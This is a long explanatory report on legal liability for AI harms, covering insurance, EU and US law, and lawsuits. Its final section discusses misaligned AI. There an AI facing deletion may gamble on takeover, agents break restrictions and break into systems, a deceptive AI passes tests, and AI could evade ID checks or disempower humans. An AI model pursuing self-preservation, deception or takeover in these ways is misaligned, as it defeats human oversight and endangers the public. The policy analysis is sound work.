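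Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would make even well-known AI companies safer. They base this on cyber insurance, which pays for losses from hacking. Insurers lacked good data because victims kept attacks secret. They doubled or tripled many premiums because of an unexpected surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020. They mostly assessed customers with questionnaires and set prices by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing. The lawyers insurers supplied after an attack sometimes discouraged written records of what had gone wrong, because an opponent might use them in court.

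Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in this market, is more hopeful about insurance against catastrophic risks. He wants a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, to cover a few major companies. It would not have to compete for customers by keeping inspections light, and it would benefit directly from paying for safety research. This answers much of the criticism drawn from cyber insurance, but only for an industry with few companies.

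*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure AI developers against losses too large for any private insurer. The cover would be compulsory, and each developer would pay a fee based on experts' estimates of the risk. If the experts' estimates matched the figures in the earlier example, the fee would be $100 million. In principle this solves the judgment-proof problem, because the developer pays before any harm occurs. A developer with $50 million could not pay the fee and would have to give up the project or continue illegally.

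### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

While scholars discussed making AI insurance compulsory, many American insurers were trying to avoid covering AI. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion in 2025 for claims arising from a customer's use or development of AI, for use in some kinds of business liability policy. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, issued three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes claims involving generative AI, including those for injury and property damage, from a company's general liability policy.

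Verisk's definition of generative AI covers any system that is trained on data and can "create content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That would include almost every chatbot. State regulators had approved more than 41% of AI exclusions and rejected less than 1%, according to presenters cited in Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. The rest were presumably still awaiting a decision.

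In July, Verisk did not know how many insurers were using its wording. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a divided market with no clear standard and many policies that did not mention AI. By November, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most clients had not checked whether they were still covered.

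Start-ups including Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch are competing to provide AI cover or help insurers price it, according to an article published by the Institute for Law & AI. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million in October. It plans to monitor its customers' AI agents, block dangerous actions and insure part of the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

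These insurers have little experience to guide them. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that merely use AI barely appeared. Such data may help insurers price a copyright claim, but they contain almost nothing about catastrophes. Existing policies would cover few catastrophes anyway, because they typically exclude acts of war and failures of critical infrastructure, and cap the payment for any single claim.

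An insurance exclusion can make a wealthy business more careful, because the business must pay for the harm with its own money. It may choose a safer model or ask the developer to share the risk. If the business has little money, the exclusion mainly leaves victims unpaid. Neither effect applies to a hobbyist who had no business insurance.

### The nuclear insurance pool

The United States has had compulsory insurance for a catastrophic risk since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to encourage private investment in nuclear power. The Act limits how much the industry must pay for an accident and requires the owners of reactors to provide the money. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains how this worked in 2025:

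- The owner of each power plant buys $500 million of private insurance for harm outside the site.
- If the harm exceeds that amount, every owner in the country contributes, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this comes to about $15 billion.
- A court can add a surcharge of up to 5%, or about $750 million in total.
- If the money runs out, Congress decides whether to provide more.

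The total is a little over $16 billion. The largest test so far was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers covered living expenses for families who had left their homes and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, around half of the private insurance then available. The contributions from other owners have never had to cover a major disaster.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes adapting the nuclear industry's liability model to leading AI developers. They would face strict liability for catastrophes up to a fixed limit, and nobody else would be liable. He argues that a limit makes the risk insurable, and that a limit well above the value of the developer's assets still improves on ordinary liability, which effectively ends at bankruptcy. He also attributes the nuclear industry's supervision of itself to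 shared risk. In one case, two senior executives ignored warnings, and the industry's own safety body forced them out by sending those warnings to their company's board and the regulator.

Weil objects that the limit leaves the public to bear the worst losses. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the $16 billion pool would cover 1.6% of the harm. He thinks the limit may be acceptable for nuclear power, because regulators know how to make reactors safe, but that nobody can write equally reliable rules for very capable AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that insurers and developers may disagree about what counts as an AI incident.

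Friedman proposes a pool without a fixed limit for each company. If one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of the harm, the others would have to pay the rest, with riskier companies contributing more. Each would then have a reason to watch its rivals and share safety techniques with them.

Both proposals require a list of members. No one can legally run a nuclear reactor in the United States without a licence, so the government knows whom to bill, and an owner cannot easily hide or move a power station. A pool for people who train AI at home would have no such list. Even if 100,000 of them joined and each contributed $10,000, they would raise only $1 billion. Honest members would also pay for harm done by people who never joined, and so would have a good reason to leave.

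### Making others in the supply chain pay

Victims can recover more money if courts also hold a developer's business partners liable. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the full amount from any responsible party, and the parties then divide the cost among themselves. For example, if a bankrupt start-up and a large cloud company were both responsible for a harmful AI service, the victim could collect the full amount from the cloud company.

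Holding a partner liable helps most when the partner can influence the developer. A cloud company can demand tests before it runs a model. A chip maker knows much less about its customers' plans, so if it had to pay for harm done with its graphics cards, it would raise the price for everyone without making any buyer more careful.

Even a long supply chain has limited assets. In the discussion of his summary, Weil estimates that sharing liability would increase the amount victims could recover less than tenfold. In the earlier example, a tenfold increase would raise that amount from the developer's $50 million to $500 million, or 0.05% of the harm.

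Holding distributors liable works better when developers are poor or anonymous, as long as they share their models publicly. A large host usually has money, and it can ask for proof of identity before accepting a file. But it may refuse too many models. Suppose a host earns $1 a year from storing a hobbyist's model but expects to pay $2 a year in damages for it. The host will delete the model, even if thousands of people use it for free and gain far more than $2. A host with millions of models would also spend less by rejecting unknown developers than by testing their work.

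A developer who publishes weights is also a distributor. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if it published a model and terrorists used a modified version to make a biological weapon. But he sees no prospect of holding Meta liable if the model helped Chinese companies catch up and an American rival then rushed out something unsafe to stay ahead. He therefore accepts that open-weight models may need direct regulation. Like a ban on hosting, liability for distributors has little effect on foreign hosts and none on unpublished models.

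### Strict liability for the most dangerous systems

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, would reserve the heaviest liability for systems that are highly autonomous, able to do many kinds of task, and as capable as human experts. A self-driving car is autonomous but does only one kind of task, so it would remain under existing rules.

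Aguirre sets out the scheme in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. Companies that create or host a system with all three properties would face strict, joint and several liability for any harm it does, but ordinary users would not. American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite, and Aguirre wants legislators to add such AI to that category. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A judge could also order a company to stop work that endangered the public.

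Developers could return to ordinary negligence rules by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that they had used little compute. Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details* sets the compute threshold at least ten times below a proposed worldwide limit of 10²⁷ operations, so at no more than 10²⁶. Byrnes's guess of 2 × 10²² operations for a new kind of AI is 5,000 times smaller than that. Unless legislators set the threshold extremely low, the compute exemption would cover cheaply trained general AI, however dangerous it was.

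Legislators could remove the compute exemption and judge every system by its three properties. This would help victims when the company responsible had money but its carelessness was hard to prove. It would make much less difference to a hobbyist with no savings, who could not pay damages under either rule. Criminal penalties and court orders would work only if officials could find the hobbyist.

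Aguirre himself writes that liability is ultimately "not the right mechanism" for preventing large-scale risks to the public. He presents it as a measure that governments could adopt quickly while they set up licensing and limits on compute. He expects those limits to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve.

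## Who is liable today when AI causes harm?

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights for free. A hobbyist fine-tunes the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and uploads the new version to a public website. A stranger downloads it and uses it to hack his neighbour's insulin pump, which puts her in hospital. She could try to sue the stranger, the hobbyist, the website or the company.

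Her claim against the stranger is legally simple because he hurt her on purpose, so he owes her damages whichever tool he used. But he may be unable to pay, or she may never find him, so she also needs to know what the other three owe. European countries are about to apply a new product liability law that covers software. In the United States, judges are adapting older law in cases against a few large companies.

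### Europe's new product liability law

European law has made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products since 1985, but lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a government is late, its residents generally have to rely on the old rules, because people cannot normally enforce a directive against a private company.

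The new rules cover only products that enter the European market or go into service there on or after that date. Open-weight models that companies published before then therefore stay under the old law.

In a recital, the European Union explains that software is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Information is not a product, and neither is "the mere source code of software". Courts have not yet decided whether model weights are a product. They will probably treat weights as software, since people run them rather than read them.

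A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. The victim can claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. Someone who loses only money, for example by answering an AI-written phishing email, has no claim under the directive.

She still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, which is difficult without the developer's records. If her claim is plausible, a court must therefore order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. A court must also presume that the product was defective if:

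- the developer fails to hand over the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage; or
- it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

When a case is so technical that proof is excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court must then presume that the defect or link exists. Developers can rebut either presumption.

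These rules should help considerably against a company that keeps test results and training logs, but less against a hobbyist who keeps none, because a court can order people to disclose only the evidence they have.

### What the neighbour could claim in Europe

Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. Removing a model's safeguards would probably be a substantial modification, because it makes the model more dangerous. A start-up that sold the altered model would therefore be strictly liable. But the directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so the hobbyist would probably not be liable under it. The neighbour could still sue him for negligence under national law.

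This exemption protects volunteers, whose code many companies use for free, but it also covers volunteers who are careless. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial, which would put it outside the exemption.

The website is even harder to sue. A distributor becomes liable only if the victim cannot identify a responsible business in the EU, asks the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier, and the distributor fails to do so within a month. A similar rule applies to some online marketplaces where consumers buy from traders. A site that stores free files may be neither a distributor nor a marketplace, and even if it is one, the open-source exemption may apply to the file.

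The original developer is the most promising of the three defendants. Giving a product away can still be a commercial activity, for instance if a company publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services. The company would argue that the model was safe when released and that the hobbyist created the defect. The neighbour could reply that a model is defective from the start if anyone can cheaply remove its safeguards. The directive bars courts from reducing a company's liability merely because a third party also contributed to the damage. But a judge would first have to find the original model defective, and no court has yet ruled on such a claim under the new law.

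If the stranger had trained the model at home for his own use, the directive would not help her, because he never supplied it or used it commercially. Governments may set up compensation schemes for victims when the liable party is insolvent or nobody is liable, but they do not have to.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive. It would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, for example by letting courts presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew it later that year. Some governments and industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product rules were enough. Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through the European Parliament, blamed industry lobbying.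 Without the directive, the neighbour's claim against the hobbyist depends on negligence rules that differ from country to country.

### Three American cases

The United States has no general law on liability for AI. The first influential case concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google.

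In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let Garcia's claims of wrongful death, negligence and product liability go ahead (MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide*, 2025). She held that the app is a product insofar as the alleged defect is in its design rather than in the ideas it expresses (Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*). The company had argued that the First Amendment barred the suit, but Conway was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis of that question cursory (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*).

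Conway also kept Google in the case, reasoning that it had allegedly played a substantial part in integrating its models into the app (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). A developer that publishes weights and never deals with the people who download them has done much less, so her ruling is only of limited help to the neighbour.

The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026 (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). They also agreed to settle with several other families, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). No jury or appeals court considered the claims, and other courts are free to disagree with Conway.

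Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It owed more than $50 million, and Disney had made an opening bid of $20 million (Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). That bid would cover less than 40% of the debts. The company's chief executive blamed legal and regulatory trouble, among other things, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Even a chatbot company with millions of users may be unable to fully compensate the people it harms.

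In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his suicide (*Raine v. OpenAI*). Their case is now one of a group in which plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous because it reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the cases to proceed together. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. The order is procedural and does not decide whether ChatGPT is defective.

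One case in the group is closer to the neighbour's because the victim was not the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two lawsuits over the deaths and a claim that ChatGPT validated Soelberg's belief that his mother was spying on him.

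Florida used consumer protection law to sue OpenAI in June 2026. The suit has ten counts, and the state wants to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable (Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026)). Florida then asked for an order that would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without outside guardrails (Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*).

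Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). This theory could work against a company that advertises to parents, but it would fail against a hobbyist who never claimed his model was safe.

### Who gets sued

Nearly all the defendants so far are large companies that victims can easily identify. In November, advocacy groups sued five leading developers to halt further development (Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (2026)). Women whom Grok users depicted in sexual deepfakes are suing Elon Musk's AI company, and a judge has refused to pause their case (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

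Lawyers in American injury cases typically take a share of the damages instead of a fee, so they earn nothing from a defendant who cannot pay and have good reason to sue companies that can. As a result, courts are developing rules for companies that run their own chatbots, but have said very little about people who alter or share open-weight models.

Some remedies also work only against a company that runs the model. In April 2026, for example, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account locked (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)).

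### Does Section 230 protect AI companies?

Congress overrode the Prodigy ruling in 1996 with Section 230, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A social network is therefore generally not liable for a user's defamatory post.

A chatbot's answer is different because the company's own model composes it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not cover generative AI, and Justice Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. Defenders of immunity reply that a chatbot's words depend on the user's prompt and on text that other people wrote. This argument is more convincing when a chatbot quotes a web page than when it gives personal advice. The Supreme Court has not decided the question, and Character Technologies argued free speech instead when it tried to have Garcia's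 suit dismissed.

The website in the neighbour's case has a stronger defence because the hobbyist provided the file. The neighbour could argue that she is suing over a dangerous product, not over publishing. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court accepted such an argument about a feature that displayed the user's speed. But Snap had designed that feature itself, whereas the website only stores a model that others designed, so the neighbour would probably lose.

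### Could the developer have foreseen the injury?

To win a negligence claim against the company or the hobbyist, the neighbour would have to show her injury was foreseeable. American courts usually ask whether a reasonable person would have expected that general kind of harm, not its exact details. A criminal's deliberate act often relieves those who acted earlier of liability, but not if the risk of such a crime is what made their conduct careless.

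The hobbyist would struggle to argue that he could not have foreseen the crime, since he had removed the safeguards against it. The company could also have expected such misuse. It would reply that every general-purpose tool has some criminal users, and that the tool's makers cannot be liable for them all. A court might then consider whether the company could have taken a reasonable precaution, such as training the model on less material about hacking.

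OpenAI is making a similar argument about a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow of one victim says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI had the gunman's conversations on its servers. The publisher of an open-weight model would have had no messages to read, so it would be harder to accuse of ignoring a warning, but it also could not have intervened.

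Liability is harder to assign when nobody intends harm. Suppose a clinic tells an AI agent to cut its pharmacy bill, and the agent cancels a patient's insulin. The legal scholar Matthew Scherer warned in 2016 that courts might attribute such harm to what a system learned after it left its designers, and so not hold the designers liable. Andrew Selbst argued in 2020 that users are also hard to hold negligent, because they often cannot predict an AI tool's particular mistakes. If both are right, the patient could have nobody to sue.

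Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that courts can hold the people who deploy AI to objective standards of care without asking what the AI intended, much as employers are liable for what their employees do. When developers have reported unexpected behaviour, it is also harder for them to claim that they could not have foreseen the harm. The eight states suing OpenAI cite its admissions about agents that broke into systems at Hugging Face, and Iowa has added a separate claim about how the company tests its agents.

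Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

### Bills that would widen liability

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Victims could sue developers for defective design, failure to warn or a broken promise about safety. Someone who deployed a system and substantially modified it could be liable as its developer. Foreign developers would have to name a U.S. agent to receive lawsuits, though a hobbyist who publishes anonymously from abroad could easily ignore that rule. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

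State AI laws differ on whether victims can sue under them. California's law on companion chatbots lets injured users claim at least $1,000 per violation. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 bans certain harmful uses of AI but lets only the attorney general enforce it. It also protects a developer when someone else uses its system in a prohibited way. Victims in Texas can still bring ordinary injury claims.

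### How gun makers won immunity

A legislature can also remove liability. In the 1990s and early 2000s, American cities sued gun makers over shootings, arguing that the companies supplied dealers who sold to criminals. Congress responded in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which blocks most lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that others commit with their products.

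One of the Act's exceptions applies when a company knowingly breaks a law on selling or marketing guns and the violation leads to the harm. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used it to sue Remington over its advertising, and the company's insurers paid them $73 million in 2022.

Mexico relied on the same exception when it sued Smith & Wesson and other companies, claiming they had aided illegal sales by supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the Act barred the suit. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Mexico had not plausibly shown that the companies took part in any illegal sale and wanted it to succeed. Knowing that some dealers broke the law, and doing too little about it, was not enough.

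This immunity removes the incentive that Shavell described, because a gun maker saves no money by checking its dealers if victims cannot sue it. A similar law for AI would protect the original developer in the neighbour's case even if a cheap precaution would have prevented her injury.

Some politicians have proposed such protection for AI. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would shield developers from many lawsuits over errors by doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use their systems, if the developers publish certain technical information. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful conduct with their models, which is closer to the gun makers' immunity.

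The November elections made such a federal law less likely, because Democrats won both chambers of Congress. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may act faster than Congress. In Illinois, OpenAI supported a 2026 bill that, as introduced, would protect developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, developers would have to publish safety reports and must not have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, so it would protect the companies best able to compensate victims and leave hobbyists with cheap models fully liable for damages they could not pay.

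## What if one failure is enough, or the AI acts on its own?

A law that stops most fraud is useful even if some continues. But if an AI system could kill millions of people, one developer who evades the law may be enough to cause a disaster. Penalties also deter only those who fear them, so they may not deter an AI that causes harm on its own.

### The arithmetic of one failure

Suppose 100 reckless or malicious people could each build a dangerous system, and the law stops 95 of them. Each of the other five has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, whatever the others do. The chance that none of the five causes one is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 67%.

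This law cuts the expected number of disasters from 20 to one, which would be a great success against ordinary crime. But if a single disaster could end civilisation, most of the danger remains. The law would have to stop 99.95% of the makers to bring the chance of any disaster down to about 1%.

All the inputs are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them:

| Makers the law fails to stop | 20% chance each | 1% chance each | 0.1% chance each |
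|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 67% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 39% | 5% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 99% | 39% |

The number of makers depends mostly on the cost of training. Byrnes thought tens of thousands of actors might be able to train brain-like AI. If 10,000 of them were reckless and the law stopped 95%, 500 would remain. Past cases suggest that 95% is optimistic, since even the December 2022 seizures missed about half of the working booters. Nobody has the data to estimate the chance that a single maker causes a catastrophe.

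The makers' chances may not be independent either. If all five used the same published method, which had a 20% chance of working for all of them and an 80% chance of working for none, the chance of a catastrophe would be 20% instead of 67%.

An imperfect law can still delay a catastrophe. Suppose 100 such people appear every year. The first catastrophe would come after about 18 days on average without the law, and after about a year with it. That delay is valuable if people use it to build defences. Otherwise, even with the law, the chance of a catastrophe within two years is 89%.

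### Why penalties would not deter an AI

The danger could come from a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not want, as well as from a person's choices. Becker's model of deterrence applies to offenders with something to lose, but an AI has no property or liberty that a court could take.

Existing law does not forbid an AI to do anything, because legal duties apply to persons. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) says that telling an AI to obey the law today is a bit like saying "cows should follow the law". Legislators could create legal duties for AIs, but they would still need a penalty that influenced an AI's behavior.

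In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that no such penalty exists under current law. A company that finds its AI only partly shares its goals has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, because a replacement that shares more of those goals is worth more to the company. An AI that understands this already expects the worst outcome for its own goals, so a court can't threaten it with anything worse. The economist George Stigler made a similar point about the death penalty, since someone who already faces it can't be deterred from a further crime by a heavier punishment.

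The prospect of deletion could even encourage an AI to take risks. According to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a system that wants to survive and expects its owners to delete it may prefer a small chance of taking over to certain defeat. It might also attack because it overestimates its strength. These arguments assume an AI that plans ahead and weighs consequences. A penalty would not deter a simpler system either, because the system would never consider it.

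The law can still threaten the person who made the AI, but a careless maker responds to the risk they believe they are taking, which may be far below the real one. If they put the chance of disaster at one in a million, a $1 million penalty is an expected loss of only $1 to them, even if the true chance is 20%. Their low estimate may be sincere, because a misaligned AI can behave well in tests.

Punishing anyone who builds such a system, whether or not it does harm, would give careless makers a reason to stop even if they expected no accident. But it would do so only if they expected officials to find out.

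### Would stronger AI protect everyone else?

The law may not be able to stop every maker, and Byrnes argued in 2022 that well-behaved AI might fail to defend the world against the dangerous AI that some of them build. He wrote that an out-of-control AI could steal resources, manipulate people with lies, and cause wars, pandemics or blackouts, and that it would not have to get people with different aims to agree on a plan. A defensive AI that found a flaw in a city's water system would need the utility's permission to fix it, while an attacker could use the flaw without asking anyone. Max Ra, a reader of Byrnes's series on brain-like AI, quotes part of his argument in a comment.

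One reply is that large, responsible organisations will have much stronger AI. If a gaming PC can run a system as able as a brilliant scientist, a data centre should be able to run one far beyond human ability. On this view, the balance of power between careful and careless owners matters most, and it favours the careful ones because they have more computers.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes answers that powerful owners might not use their AI to protect everyone. They might fail to coordinate, find attack easier than defence, or not try. He compares this to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Governments have many clever people and great power, yet they had not banned this research when he wrote in 2023.

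The comparison is imperfect, because some scientists support this research and expect it to help prepare for pandemics. But far more people would want to build cheap AI, and they would also expect benefits from it.

Byrnes also argues that the danger depends on what an AI can do in absolute terms. If designing and releasing a deadly virus takes the ability of one brilliant scientist, then a system with that ability is dangerous even if a stronger one exists elsewhere. This argument is more convincing for viruses than for cyberattacks. A stronger AI might find and fix software flaws before a weaker one can exploit them. Against a new virus, even a much more capable defender would have to manufacture vaccines and get them to billions of people, while the attacker would only have to release the virus once.

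Another reply is that the first general AI will run on the world's largest computers, so obedient systems will be available to advise people before anyone can run general AI at home. Byrnes doubts this because researchers run far more experiments on small computers than on giant ones. A start-up or university group might discover a much better algorithm and develop it with whatever hardware it had.

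Even AI that obeys its users could become dangerous as it spreads. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that the number of self-improving systems, each obeying its own user, will grow unless someone acts decisively to prevent it. If one failure is enough to cause a disaster, each new user adds to the risk.

### Designing AI to obey the law

Since penalties would not deter an AI, some lawyers want developers to design AI to follow the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose this for AI agents, which are systems that can carry out tasks on a computer. A law-following agent would refuse illegal orders from its user and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. They call an agent without these limits an "AI henchman".

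Language models can read statutes and court decisions directly, so programmers don't have to translate each law into code, as older proposals assumed. The models have also become good at it. According to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, a model from 2022 earned no better than a B on law school exams, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But a model that can understand a rule may still break it. The 1,000 OpenAI agents that broke the company's restrictions could probably understand them.

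Under the proposal, AI agents would have legal duties without the full rights of a person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical study, calls this the proposal's central innovation. Legislators would also place duties on people who develop, possess, deploy or use agents. For example, developers might have to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law, and it might be an offence to knowingly possess an agent that does not.

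O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and their co-authors do not think penalties after the fact would be enough. Officials may struggle to detect what a deceptive agent did or to prove that it caused the harm, and a company may be unable to pay. They want agents to pass tests before being deployed in the riskiest settings. They are most confident about this for AI agents used by governments, because officials are often immune from lawsuits. They are unsure what to require of private developers, and warn that strict limits on possession could create risks of their own.

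A maker who ignores the law could leave out the training that makes an agent law-abiding. Someone who downloads a law-abiding model could fine-tune it until it stops refusing. Chip makers might build processors that run only certified agents, but millions of ordinary graphics cards already exist.

Another part of the proposal could affect lawless makers indirectly. The government's agents could refuse to do business with any agent that lacked an ID showing it had passed a legal test. If banks, shops and cloud companies did the same, an uncertified agent would find it harder to rent computers or buy materials. Like other gatekeepers, these businesses could be evaded. The agent could steal an ID, pay a person to act for it, or break into computers without trading with anyone.

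Law-following design could therefore prevent many accidents among people who start from a ready-made model and do not want to break the law. It would reduce the number of dangerous makers in the arithmetic above, but would not affect the few who train their own systems and do not care about the rules.

### Giving AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein would make AI deterrable by giving it rights. They describe relations between humans and a capable, misaligned AI as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack includes switching the AI off or retraining it, while an AI attack means trying to disempower people permanently. The payoffs measure how far each side achieves its goals:

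| | Humans leave the AI alone | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 3,000 each | AI 0, humans 5,000 |
| **AI attacks** | AI 5,000, humans 0 | 1,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If humans leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking instead of 3,000. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back instead of nothing. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each, although both would have preferred peace. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are arbitrary, and any others in the same order would lead to the same result.

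A right not to be deleted would not reliably solve the problem. Suppose the right moved 1,500 from humans to the AI whenever humans exploited it and it obeyed. The AI would get 1,500, more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and humans would keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Now suppose that a one-sided attack, such as exploiting an AI that obeys, is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. No transfer would then satisfy both sides, because the AI would still need more than 1,000 to obey, and that would leave humans with less than 2,999. The AI might also doubt that humans would respect the right once they had something to gain by breaking it.

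Salib and Goldstein instead want AI systems to be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI could then trade, for example by developing a cancer treatment in return for computing power. Both sides would gain from each trade and could expect many more, so either would lose a lot by starting a war.

War would also destroy part of what the two sides were fighting over. Suppose it destroyed 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each would expect 40% from fighting, so both would do better under any peaceful division that gave each more than 40%. If the two sides can also trade, peace becomes stable, but war is stable too if each side expects the other to attack. The law would help partly by showing the AI that humans intend to cooperate.

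Once an AI owned property, a court could confiscate it. Legislators could fine an AI or bar it from certain kinds of business if it improved its own abilities without human oversight, bought weapons or political influence, or refused to report how it used its computing power. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI a right to copy itself freely, because a large number of cooperating copies could upset the balance.

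They accept that none of this would restrain an AI strong enough to defeat humanity while losing almost nothing. In that case, they write, "We are dead either way." Their proposal is meant for systems that are too strong to control easily but still have something to lose in a war or gain from trade.

Cheap hardware might make an AI less dependent on people. Byrnes imagines one that survives a global disaster with a server, a solar panel and one remote-controlled robot, which builds more robots from salvaged car parts. This would be close to impossible if controlling each robot took 10,000 advanced graphics cards. But if one card were enough, an AI might lose less by destroying the civilisation that makes its chips, though it could still gain from trade.

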